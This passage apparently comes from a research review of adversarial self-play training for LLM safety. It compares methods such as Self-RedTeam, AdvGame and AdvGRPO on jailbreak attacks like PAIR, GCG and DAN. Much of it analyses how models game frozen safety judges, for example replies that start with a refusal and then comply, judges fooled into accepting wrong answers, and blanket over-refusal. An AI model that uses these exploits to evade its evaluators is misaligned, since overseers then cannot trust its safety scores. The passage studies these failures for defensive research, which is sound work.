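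WildJailbreak isn't a fully independent test of AdvGame, because its plain requests supplied AdvGame's seeds, and Paulus and colleagues used 256 prompts from each of its disguised harmful and harmless subsets to monitor training. PAIR is a more independent test because it builds new prompts against the finished model. PAIR's attacks on Qwen succeeded 45.0% of the time before training, 7.2% after pairwise DPO and 15.0% after scalar GRPO.

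GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find strings of mostly meaningless characters, still succeeded 25.3% of the time against the DPO version of AdvGame, compared with 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's KL penalty keeps its attacker close to readable text, so the defender is never trained on such strings. Paulus and colleagues leave them to separate filters that detect unnatural text.

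The main comparison changes both the judge and the training algorithm, so it can't isolate the effect of pairwise judging. Two ablations on Qwen isolate it better. With DPO, the defender was safer and had better general ability with a pairwise judge than with a scalar one. With GRPO, the pairwise judge also made the defender safer but noticeably reduced its general ability, so the main GRPO results use the scalar judge. Paulus and colleagues add that a better-designed scalar reward might close some of the gap between the two judges.

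Generating the training data with the averaged model made the DPO version safer but the GRPO version less safe. In another ablation, the defender was less safe when trained against a fixed attacker that had learned only the required format, though its general ability did not change. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the attacker is worth training. Hidden reasoning made AdvGame's attacker slightly less useful for training, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it made attacks more varied.

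### Several rewards from one judge

AdvGRPO returns to scalar scores but splits them into parts. GPT-4.1 rates a reply to a harmful request from 0 to 10 on how well it follows the request's intent (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

𝒜 = a(c + d)/200

A fully compliant reply rated 10 for intent, harm and detail gives the attacker 1 point. A reply rated 10 for intent, 0 for harm and 8 for detail still gives it 0.4. The attacker's second reward has the same form but is based on ratings of its prompt for faithfulness, strategy and fluency, with faithfulness as the multiplier.

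Whether a zero-sum attacker profits from gibberish depends on what the judge measures. Here, a garbled reply follows no intent, so a is 0 and the multiplication leaves the attacker with no reward, even though the two players' attack rewards are exact opposites. The defender has an incentive to produce gibberish instead, because it earns the full 1 − 𝒜 for answering a harmful request that way. Its KL penalty and its separate reward for helping with harmless requests discourage such answers.

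Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the attacker alone, then trained it together with a Qwen2.5-7B defender, switching between the two every 10 steps. The first stage was necessary because removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it to attack. With a single prompt, an abliterated Llama-3.1-8B succeeded against GPT-4.1 on only 14.1% of the AdvBench test set. Training raised Qwen2.5-14B's success rate from 23.3% to 79.1%, and to 90.0% when it could continue the conversation over several turns.

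Training against a stronger attacker also produced a safer defender. The defender's ASR on WildJailbreak was 31.7% after training against Qwen2.5-7B and 21.2% after training against Qwen2.5-14B. But its compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless requests was also lower with the larger attacker, falling from 95.6% to 88.8%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare these defenders with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame by copying the figures that Paulus and colleagues published. The two groups tested with different judges, which changes even the untrained model's scores, so it is fairer to compare each defender with its own starting point. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit AdvGRPO with higher compliance on XSTest than AdvGame, 93.6% or 95.6% against 81.2%. But the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.6% in their test and 82.4% in that of Paulus and colleagues, so neither method changed compliance much.

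| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak ASR before and after | Relative fall | Harmless XSTest requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, tested by Liu and colleagues | 86.4% → 48.9% | 43% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| AdvGame, pairwise DPO | 69.6% → 8.5% | 88% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGame, scalar GRPO | 69.6% → 22.3% | 68% | 82.4% → 85.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9% → 31.7% | 63% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
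| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 75% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

AdvGame's pairwise version still has the best result on WildJailbreak, but it was trained on requests from that data set. AdvGRPO took its harmful requests from AdvBench, so WildJailbreak is a harder test of whether AdvGRPO's safety carries over to new requests.

### Whether GRPO is stable

Paulus and colleagues report that GRPO made training unstable. The players' rewards fluctuated strongly, and the defender's reward on validation prompts declined. They say better tuning or a better reward might fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that GRPO can be stable, based on an ablation with three random seeds for each version of AdvGRPO. The table gives the means and standard deviations after 300 steps.

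| Version | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGRPO | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 95.6 ± 1.8% |
| Rewards added up before normalisation | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% | 96.8 ± 2.1% |
| Players switch after every step | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 96.3 ± 1.0% |
| Attacker starts without training | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 96.9 ± 1.0% |

The two groups mean different things by stability. Bullwinkel and colleagues point to the defender staying helpful on harmless requests in all 12 runs, while Paulus and colleagues looked at how much the rewards moved. AdvGRPO's rewards also fluctuated before settling after about 500 steps in the main run. Although the defender stayed helpful, its safety varied widely between seeds in two of the four versions.

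Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why an untrained attacker might harm training. The defender easily deflects weak attacks, so its replies all earn nearly the same reward. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group of outputs, so it has little to learn from. The explanation is plausible, but three seeds provide weak evidence for it. On WildJailbreak, starting with an untrained attacker raised the mean ASR by 10.3 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 10.2.

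The ablation also doesn't explain why AdvGRPO avoided the trouble in AdvGame. The defender stayed helpful when any one of AdvGRPO's three components was removed, so no single one was necessary. AdvGRPO also uses a different judge and trains only LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model), and either difference could have helped.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

A defender can learn only from the attacks it sees, so their variety matters as well as their success. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam's attacker, which is trained through self-play, with one trained against a fixed defender. The attacker trained against the fixed defender kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its seeds were about something else. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of this attacker's attacks.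 In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. Self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning.

This result makes sense if the attacker adapts to the defender's weaknesses. Against a fixed defender, an attack that works once will keep working, so the attacker can keep earning reward by repeating it. A defender that learns to resist the attack removes that reward. Liu and colleagues also found that the self-play attacks had a perplexity of 24.7 under the original model, compared with 8.6 for the others, meaning their wording was much less predictable to that model. They take this as a sign of novelty, though clumsy wording would also raise perplexity.

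AdvGRPO's attackers also became repetitive, nearly always presenting a harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that keep individual token choices more random, and trained each attacker for 200 steps.

The first remedy, a bonus for randomness, reduced the overlap in wording between attacks from 0.42 to 0.30, but the attack success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker added documentaries and training courses as settings for the same trick. A stronger bonus made its text incoherent. The second remedy, which rebalances the updates to individual tokens, had little effect on diversity or success. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs a reward for new strategies, since new wording alone doesn't produce them.

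They attribute the repetition largely to GRPO, which reinforces whichever framing already works. But all three attackers in this comparison trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, and Liu and colleagues' attacker collapsed against a fixed opponent without GRPO, so the fixed opponent may be part of the cause. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report the problem in joint training, and suggest that it explains why their defender remained weak against DAN prompts. Measuring diversity in AdvGRPO with and without a learning defender would help separate the two explanations.

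### The dispute over shared parameters

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (2026) freezes a base model and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each role, a compromise between using one model and two that takes fewer resources than training two full models. It argues that in Self-RedTeam, an update to the attacker also shifts the defender's boundary between acceptable and unacceptable prompts. The model can then become consistent with itself, so that its attacks no longer challenge its defences. The paper also argues that such training can reach an equilibrium in which the defender always refuses. A NeuronFeed news summary, *researchers expose critical flaws in ai safety self play training methods*, reports that tests on Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 14 billion parameters supported the claim that the attacks stop challenging the defences.

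Liu and colleagues' results show that a shared model keeps some adversarial pressure. Its attacks were more varied than those of an attacker facing a fixed defender, and as a defender it did better on WildJailbreak than a model trained on fixed prompts. The researchers had to normalise the rewards for each role separately before one model could learn from opposite goals. None of these comparisons includes two separate models that learn together under the same judge and rewards, which is what the dispute is about.

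AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam also doesn't show whether separate parameters help, because even the scalar version of AdvGame, the closest match, also uses a different judge and different attacker rewards. One practical advantage of separate models is that the attacker can be larger than the defender, as in AdvGRPO.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* presents *Safety Self-Play*, the system with the lowest attack success rates. It uses a shared model, zero-sum rewards and a scalar judge, the three features that Paulus and colleagues reject, and trains on 5,000 harmful goals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 2.4% for PAIR and from 85.2% to 1.7% for GCG. ACE-safety, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, reached 3.1% for PAIR and 2.5% for GCG. On Vicuna-7B, ACE-safety did better than *Safety Self-Play* on three of the six attacks.

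Safety Self-Play also stores its failures and trains on them again. The program gives each stored item a priority of

(1 − r) + c√(ln N/(n + 1))

Here r is the item's latest reward (between 0 and 1), n is how often the program has replayed it, N is the number of items in the pool, and c weights the second term. With c = 1 and 100 items, a failure with a reward of 0.25 and nine replays has a priority of 1.43. One with a reward of 0.5 and no replays has a priority of 2.65, so the program replays it first. The program removes an item once its reward passes a threshold. This keeps old attacks in training until the defender can handle them, although the defender can become vulnerable again to an attack that has left the pool.

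These ASRs aren't comparable with AdvGame's because the tests and judges differ. Over-refusal may also partly explain the low ASRs, since the training gives refusals the maximum score and includes no harmless requests.

### Testing for an equilibrium

Better scores on held-out attacks are evidence that training made a model safer, at least by the standards of the judge that scored the test, but they don't establish that the attacker and defender reached an equilibrium. A direct test would freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving, then freeze the original attacker and train a new defender in the same way. Farnia and Ozdaglar ran one side of this test on GANs. The red-teaming experiments mostly measure how often known attacks succeed, which gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could still gain.

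Even that minimum can be informative. PAIR's 10.8% success rate against the Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-14B comes from single prompts, which Self-RedTeam's attacker could in principle write. If WildGuard-7B also classified the replies as harmful, those prompts would contradict the guarantee that holds at equilibrium, but the test used another classifier, so this isn't certain. A few successful attacks would prove less about AdvGame, because its KL penalty leaves harmful replies some probability even at equilibrium.

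Flat reward curves are also ambiguous. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose AdvGRPO's final defender at the point where the attack reward stopped changing, because they saw no further improvement by either player after that. They also warn that longer training could overfit the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies. Rewards would level off at an equilibrium, but also if the attacker used only one strategy and the defender had learned to resist it. This second explanation is at least partly right for AdvGRPO, because DAN prompts still succeeded against its best defender 24% of the time.

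## How players exploit a frozen judge

The defenders in these experiments trained against frozen judges, which make mistakes that training never corrects. A player that trains long enough against such a judge can raise its score by finding those mistakes. The attacker and the defender benefit from different mistakes, and the ones that help the defender are harder to notice.

### Two directions of exploitation

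The attacker is rewarded when the judge counts a harmless reply, such as gibberish or a sensible answer misclassified as an evasion, as a failure by the defender. The attacker hasn't found a weakness that matters, so the defender then trains to fix the wrong thing. But the attacks and replies look odd, so a developer who reads a sample can notice the problem.

The defender gains when the judge scores harmful or useless output as safe. Training then appears to be working, because the judge flags fewer and fewer replies as harmful. In a zero-sum game, the attacker gets no reward for exposing the error either, so the error can persist in the released model.

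Some exploits work even when the judge's verdict is correct, because the reward formula turns that verdict into points for the wrong player. Designers can fix the formula once they notice the problem, but a frozen judge will repeat a wrong verdict throughout training.

### Loopholes for the attacker

AdvGame's rewards give the attacker no special benefit for writing gibberish, and its faithfulness check deters the attacker from changing the subject. AdvGame needs that check only because its main judge isn't shown the attacker's prompt. Paulus and colleagues hide the prompt because showing it would give the attacker more ways to manipulate the verdict. For instance, a prompt could describe a harmless reply in advance as dangerous. With the prompt hidden, the attacker can influence this judge only through what the defender writes.

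The faithfulness judge compares each prompt with the original request before the defender replies, so a change of subject doesn't distort the defender's training. But this judge has to read the attacker's prompt, so the attacker may still be able to exploit it. Paulus and colleagues use a single model, with different instructions, for all the judging, so one weakness in that model could affect every verdict.

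Self-RedTeam's faithfulness check is looser, because it compares only the classes of the rewrite and the seed. It does not penalize an attacker that turns a harmful request about one subject into a harmful request about another. The attacker's instructions tell it to stay on topic, but the reward does not enforce this.

Changing the class lowers the attacker's faithfulness reward, though perhaps by too little. The first example of Self-RedTeam uses illustrative rewards of 1 point for harmfulness, 1 for refusal and 0.5 for faithfulness. If the seed is harmless, a faithful rewrite that the defender answers properly earns the attacker −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5. If the attacker instead writes a harmful prompt and the defender obeys it, the attacker earns 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is 3 points more.

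When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, the attacker's faithfulness fell to about 60%, meaning that roughly two in five of its rewrites no longer matched the class of their seed. Its success rate stayed high throughout. They conclude that the attacker relied on unfaithful rewrites instead of finding a broader range of attacks.

A multiplier is harder to outweigh than a penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, use one in EvoSafety, a system that trains an attacker and a defender in alternation around a frozen "victim" model. They found that an attacker that trains only on the judge's harmfulness score can earn high rewards from replies that have drifted away from the original request. Their attacker's reward is therefore

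R = 1[sim(a, r) > τ] · J

Here a is the attacker's prompt, r is the original request, and J is the judge's score for the reply: 0 for safe, ½ for controversial and 1 for unsafe. The first factor is 1 if the measured similarity between a and r exceeds the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise, so an off-topic prompt gets no reward however harmful the reply. Earlier methods compared the reply with the request, so the victim model had to answer even the useless prompts. AdvGRPO also uses a product, but with a graded faithfulness rating instead of a threshold.

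Similarity is an imperfect measure of whether two prompts have the same intent. A question about preventing poisoning resembles one about carrying it out, while a well-disguised attack may share few words with the request it disguises. A strict similarity threshold could therefore reject the attacks that a defender most needs to see.

An attacker can also cheat while staying on topic. It could put the harmful answer in its own prompt and ask the defender to repeat it, so a harmful reply would be weak evidence of what the defender was willing to supply itself. Or it could steer the conversation into a language the judge reads poorly. A faithfulness check alone would miss both, because the prompt keeps the intent of the original request.

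### Loopholes for the defender

The defender's simplest exploit is to refuse everything. In EvoSafety, the defender is a small model that writes a short safety text to go before the user's prompt to the victim model. Zhang and colleagues report that if the defender trains only on harmful requests, it can learn to produce the same generic refusal text whatever the input. To counter this, they mix in school math problems that another model reliably solves. The defender gets 0.8 points if the victim answers correctly, plus up to 0.2 for brevity, and nothing if the safety text leads the victim to a wrong answer.

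This removes the reward for refusing everything, but a defender could still refuse every question about medicines or locks and score full marks on the mathematics problems, which don't sound dangerous. Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds resemble harmful requests in form, so using them penalises that kind of over-refusal more directly.

No such remedy exists for harmful replies that the judge classifies as safe, because the designers don't know in advance what those replies look like. Training curves are also a poor guide to whether the players are exploiting the judge. When Paulus and colleagues compared scalar and pairwise judges, both players' reward curves looked better with the scalar judge, although it produced the worse defender. They point out that different judges produced the two sets of curves, so higher curves alone don't show that training went better. To measure exploitation, researchers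 need a second, trusted assessment of harmfulness that they don't use in training.

### Measuring exploitation when the answers are known

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), which used a separate "gold" reward model to check the imperfect one used in training. As training pushed the imperfect model's score up, the gold score first rose and then fell, and the decline followed predictable curves.

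Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied a case in which the true objective barely improved. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school math problems. A frozen judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and Wang based the reward on the judge's probability that the solution was right. The experiment had no attacker and no KL penalty. Because every problem has a known answer, Wang could count how many wrong solutions the judge accepted.

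Each judge accepts some wrong answers before training begins. If FPR₀ is that initial share and FPR the share later on, the *fooled fraction* is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The value of h is 0 at the start and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. The Qwen2.5-3B judge initially accepted 26.5% of the 0.5B model's wrong answers and later accepted 86%, so h was about 0.81. The table shows how the 0.5B model fared against judges of different sizes and families.

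| Frozen judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | In steps 101–150 | Steps until h reached 0.5 | Model's true accuracy at step 150 (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 19 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 19 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 26 | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 25 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 44 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | About 190 | 33% |

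The figure of 190 for Qwen2.5-7B is an estimate, because three of its four runs ended before h reached 0.5. With the weaker judges, half the remaining room for error was gone within 20 to 45 steps. The accepted answers contained no strange strings or appeals to the judge. In one example, the 1.5B model took a series of correct steps, then added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

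None of the 12 combinations of model and judge raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points at any stage. To test whether the judges caused this, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The 1.5B model then improved by 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress came from the judges. The 0.5B model showed no clear gain even with correct answers, so the judges can't fully explain its lack of improvement.

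In Wang's experiments, the eventual depth of exploitation depended more on how well the judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones at the outset than on how capable it was compared with the model it scored, although 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Wang tested the effect of relative capability with a pair of cases chosen in advance. The 3B judge was 6.3 times the size of the 0.5B model it scored, while the 7B judge was only 4.9 times the size of the 1.5B model. If relative capability were decisive, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool, but the 0.5B model fooled it 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B model fooled the 7B judge. Size alone does not protect a judge either, since OLMo-2-7B did far worse than Qwen2.5-7B.

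These step counts don't apply directly to red-team training. Liu and colleagues stop Self-RedTeam after 200 steps, by which time most of Wang's judges had largely failed. But they use a KL penalty, and their highest learning rate is a sixth of Wang's.

### Measuring exploitation of a safety judge

Safety has no answer key, so Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used other judges and human readers instead in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps on a fixed pool of harmful and harmless prompts, again without an attacker. The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a reply is harmful.

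Lee and colleagues focus on *confident misses*, harmful replies that Jev passes as safe with at least 93% confidence. Many systems send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge, so these replies would not get a second check. To identify the harmful replies, they used Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, two models not used in the reward. They then compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299.

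Lee and colleagues distinguish between the amount of missed harm and its share of all harm. In one Llama run, harmful replies fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of replies to harmful prompts, and Jev's confident misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Because the misses fell proportionally less, their share of the remaining harm rose from 14% to 18%. They call this *concentration*. They reserve *escape* for a rise in the amount, which would mean that training had moved harmful behaviour to where the judge couldn't detect it.

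The table gives the amount of confidently missed harm, as a percentage of replies to harmful prompts, for two Llama runs with each reward.

| Reward for replies to harmful prompts | Run | Change according to Qwen3Guard | Change according to gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.44 |
| Jev's probability | 2 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 1 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 1.42 → 1.98 |
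| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 2 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.49 → 2.16 |
| WildGuard's probability | 1 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 |
| WildGuard's probability | 2 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 |

When the reward was Jev's probability, missed harm as measured by Qwen3Guard fell in all 11 runs, which covered both base models and several variants of the training. Turning the same probability into a yes-or-no reward made missed harm rise by more than half. A yes-or-no reward treats a doubtful reply the same as a clearly safe one, because any reply that Jev rates less than 50% likely to be harmful gets the full reward. It also gave all eight replies to a harmful prompt the same score in 92% of groups, which left the training algorithm nothing to learn from in those groups.

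The problem would not have shown up on an ordinary benchmark. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, training with the yes-or-no reward still lowered the attack success rate from 28.7% to about 16.5%. Self-RedTeam also rewards its players with yes-or-no labels, but it uses a different judge and a different kind of training.

The WildGuard rows are more directly relevant to Self-RedTeam, which uses WildGuard as its judge. According to gpt-oss-120b's labels, confidently missed harm doubled in one run and rose less clearly in the other. Most of the replies behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe, so by its labels confidently missed harm barely changed.

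Two human annotators examined 200 late replies from two of the Jev runs. Of the 60 that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13% received a final label of harmful. The reference judges had thus overstated the missed harm in these runs seven- to ninefold. The annotators often disagreed with each other, and no confident miss got a harmful label from both. Some apparent exploitation may therefore be text that people disagree about. The annotators didn't read any replies from the WildGuard runs, so the doubling there has no human confirmation.

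### Errors that judges share

Researchers often respond to concerns about judge exploitation by scoring the finished model with a second judge. If the second judge's scores also improve, they infer that the improvement is real. That inference is strong only if the two judges make different mistakes.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently missed 30 of them and WildGuard missed 33. The two had 16 misses in common, compared with about 4 (30 × 33/267) if their errors were independent. Llama-Guard-3, another safety classifier, missed 15 of Jev's 30, compared with about 3 if its errors were independent of Jev's.

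Larger general-purpose models also missed nearly all of the hardest cases. In the human audit, 10 replies that Jev had confidently passed were labeled harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one. The sample is small and the labels are contested, but these results don't support the idea that a stronger model would catch what a smaller classifier misses.

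Errors that judges share matter more in training than they seem to on a fixed test. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are harmful, with the same mix as those 267. If we count a harmful reply as caught unless WildGuard confidently misses it, WildGuard catches 88% of them, so the measured harmful share is 8.8%. Now suppose the model trains against Jev until all its harmful replies are of the kind Jev misses, while the true share stays at 10%. WildGuard catches only 14 of 30 such replies, so the measured share is 4.7%. Measured harm would fall by almost half with no real improvement, even though WildGuard took no part in training.

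This case is extreme, and Lee and colleagues' results with Jev's probability do not resemble it. But it shows that a second judge's scores can also show a large improvement that never happened. Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because at least one judge must be wrong and a person can read the disputed replies.

### Self-RedTeam's case against judge exploitation

Liu and colleagues argue that Self-RedTeam's gains are not an artefact of WildGuard, and offer three kinds of evidence.

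They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard as the judge and then scored it with WildGuard. It did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the defender trained with WildGuard. If the WildGuard-trained defender had learned to exploit errors peculiar to WildGuard, it should have had an advantage when WildGuard did the scoring, but it had none. This is good evidence against that form of exploitation, but it can't rule out exploitation of errors that the two judges share. Lee and colleagues found one such error when they used WildGuard as the reward. Both judges failed to flag responses that begin as refusals and turn into compliance.

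The attacks that adapt to the defender provide better evidence, because neither WildGuard nor Qwen3Guard scored them. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. The rate for AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, fell from 55.5% to 33.6%. The success rate of the multi-turn X-Teaming attacks, which GPT-4o judged, fell only from 88% to 80%. Liu and colleagues used 50 harmful behaviours for that test, so the drop amounts to four behaviours. Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR against a Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B and found a smaller drop, from 45.0% to 37.2%.

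The last argument is the weakest. Liu and colleagues write that four test sets, including DAN and XSTest, use predefined labels and no guard model, and that Self-RedTeam improves on all four. But a predefined label can only show whether the request is harmful. According to their appendix, a harmfulness or refusal classifier still judges the reply, after the program cuts it to 512 tokens. In their first argument, they also count these four sets among the eight measures that improved under WildGuard's scoring. And on StrongREJECT, one of the four, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of safe replies fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

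### The unchanged score on DAN

Paulus and colleagues independently tested a Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint supplied by the Self-RedTeam team, using the same evaluation software but with GPT-4o as the judge. The table compares their attack success rates with the Self-RedTeam team's. WildGuardTest, like HarmBench, contains both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks.

| Test | Liu and colleagues | Relative fall | Paulus and colleagues | Relative fall |
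|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 43% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 41% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 16.3% → 4.4% | 73% | 11.9% → 3.8% | 68% |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks | 27.8% → 16.1% | 42% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 47% |
| WildGuardTest, jailbreaks | 30.3% → 17.9% | 41% | 38.6% → 22.0% | 43% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 43% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 0% |

The relative improvement was almost the same under GPT-4o's scoring as under WildGuard's on four of the five tests, but on DAN, GPT-4o's scores showed no improvement. The agreement on the four tests makes it unlikely that the gains came mostly from exploiting WildGuard's errors, unless GPT-4o shares most of those errors.

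A mix-up of checkpoints is a poor explanation. Liu and colleagues trained several variants of this model, with and without self-play, hidden reasoning and supervised examples, and by their scoring every variant had a DAN rate of 22.2% or lower. The GPT-4o results on WildJailbreak show a relative fall of 41%, which is closest to the 43% that Liu and colleagues found for the full method. The other variants' falls ranged from 31% to 63%, and none was within 6 points of 41%. The checkpoint could still come from an earlier training run, since Paulus and colleagues' paper appeared before the final version of Liu and colleagues', but that run would have to match the later one on four tests and differ only on DAN.

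The judge's instructions and the metric are more plausible causes. Paulus and colleagues told GPT-4o to assess whether a reply was harmful, not whether it was a refusal. The distinction clearly matters on XSTest's harmful requests, where the untrained Qwen2.5-7B failed 11.0% of the time in Liu and colleagues' evaluation and 1.0% in Paulus and colleagues'. But on DAN, the two evaluations gave similar rates for the untrained model, 39.0% and 36.3%, and differed substantially only after training.

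If both groups scored similar replies, GPT-4o must have found harm in at least 18% of the DAN replies that Liu and colleagues' classifier passed (the 14.1-point gap divided by the 77.8% that passed). Replies that open with a refusal and then comply would have this effect, and Lee and colleagues saw Llama learn to write them when WildGuard supplied the reward. If such replies caused the gap, the DAN result would be a real instance of the defender exploiting its judge. Cutting answers to 512 tokens could also hide harmful text late in a reply.

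Other evidence is against a general failure on DAN. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the Self-RedTeam code, its rate on DAN, as scored by GPT-4o, improved from 49.3% to 32.3%. Differences in how the two groups prompted the Qwen model may have contributed, because Self-RedTeam trains its defender with a special instruction to reason before answering. Two of the rates agree to the decimal, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Scoring one saved set of DAN replies with both evaluators, and having people read the replies on which they disagree, would show which explanation is right.

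## Experiments in which the scorer learns

A scorer that keeps learning could correct the errors that a frozen judge repeats, but it needs correct labels for the text the players are currently writing. Those labels must come from outside the game, because if the players could influence them, the scorer might learn to approve the players' exploits. Most experiments with learning scorers therefore concern tasks such as imitation, mathematics, code and music, where outside labels are easier to obtain than they are for harmfulness.

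### Labels from a teacher model's answers

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" when only the teacher's text is available. Their main teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The student, G, acts as the generator. The discriminator, D, starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives each response a single score. For each prompt x, D compares the teacher's response y_t with the student's response G(x), and training lowers the loss

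L = −log σ(D(y_t) − D(G(x)))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula that AdvGame uses for its judge's preferences, but in GAD the teacher's response always counts as the better one. The student learns through GRPO, with D(G(x)) as its reward.

If D gives the teacher's response 2 points and the student's 1, the loss is 0.31. If the student then exploits a weakness in D and scores 2.5, the loss rises to 0.97 and the gradient pushing the two scores apart becomes 2.3 times as large. The student's most successful exploits therefore produce the strongest corrections to D. As in any GAN, nobody has to label the responses, because the label is simply which model wrote each one. With 200,000 prompts, eight student responses to each and two passes through the data, D trains on about 3.2 million labelled student responses.

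Chi and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. They fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers, trained a discriminator on that student's outputs for two epochs, froze the discriminator and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers to the test prompts average 329. The student's response length did not jump like this when the discriminator kept learning.

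This comparison uses only response length, since Chi and colleagues give no quality scores for the frozen run. Length also changed with the learning discriminator, as Qwen2.5-7B's average response grew from 345 tokens to 414. Chi and colleagues considered only saved models with an acceptable response length when choosing which one to report.

GAD improved response quality consistently but modestly. With GPT-4o as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 50.8 after GAD, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. In nearly all the comparisons, human annotators also preferred GAD's responses more than half the time.

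### Labels from a rule-based checker

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to solve mathematics problems and updates its reward model in the same loop. The reward model scores each response using the question and a reference answer.

A simple program can also compare a response's final answer with the reference, but it rejects many correct responses because of their format. On a benchmark called VerifyBench, such a checker accepted only 345 of 549 correct responses (63%). Its acceptances were much more reliable, since 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct (96%). Cooper uses these acceptances as labels:

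1. For each question, the program picks one of the model's current responses that the checker accepts, o_pos.
2. An assistant language model rewrites it so that the reasoning ends in a wrong answer, o_neg, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong.
3. The reward model trains to lower −log σ(R(q, a, o_pos) − R(q, a, o_neg)).

The loss has the same form as GAD's, but the labels are based on correctness instead of authorship. If the program can't build a valid pair for a question, it skips the reward model's update for that question.

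The table compares Cooper with a frozen copy of the same reward model and with the checker used directly as the reward. The figures are average accuracies on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

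Hong and colleagues report averages of 54.9% and 38.9% for the first two Qwen rows, but averaging their scores on the individual tests gives the lower figures shown here. The drop in accuracy under the frozen reward model is therefore larger than they state. Around step 120 of the Qwen run, accuracy on one of the tests began to fall sharply while the frozen model's rewards jumped to nearly 1. Under Cooper, rewards stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

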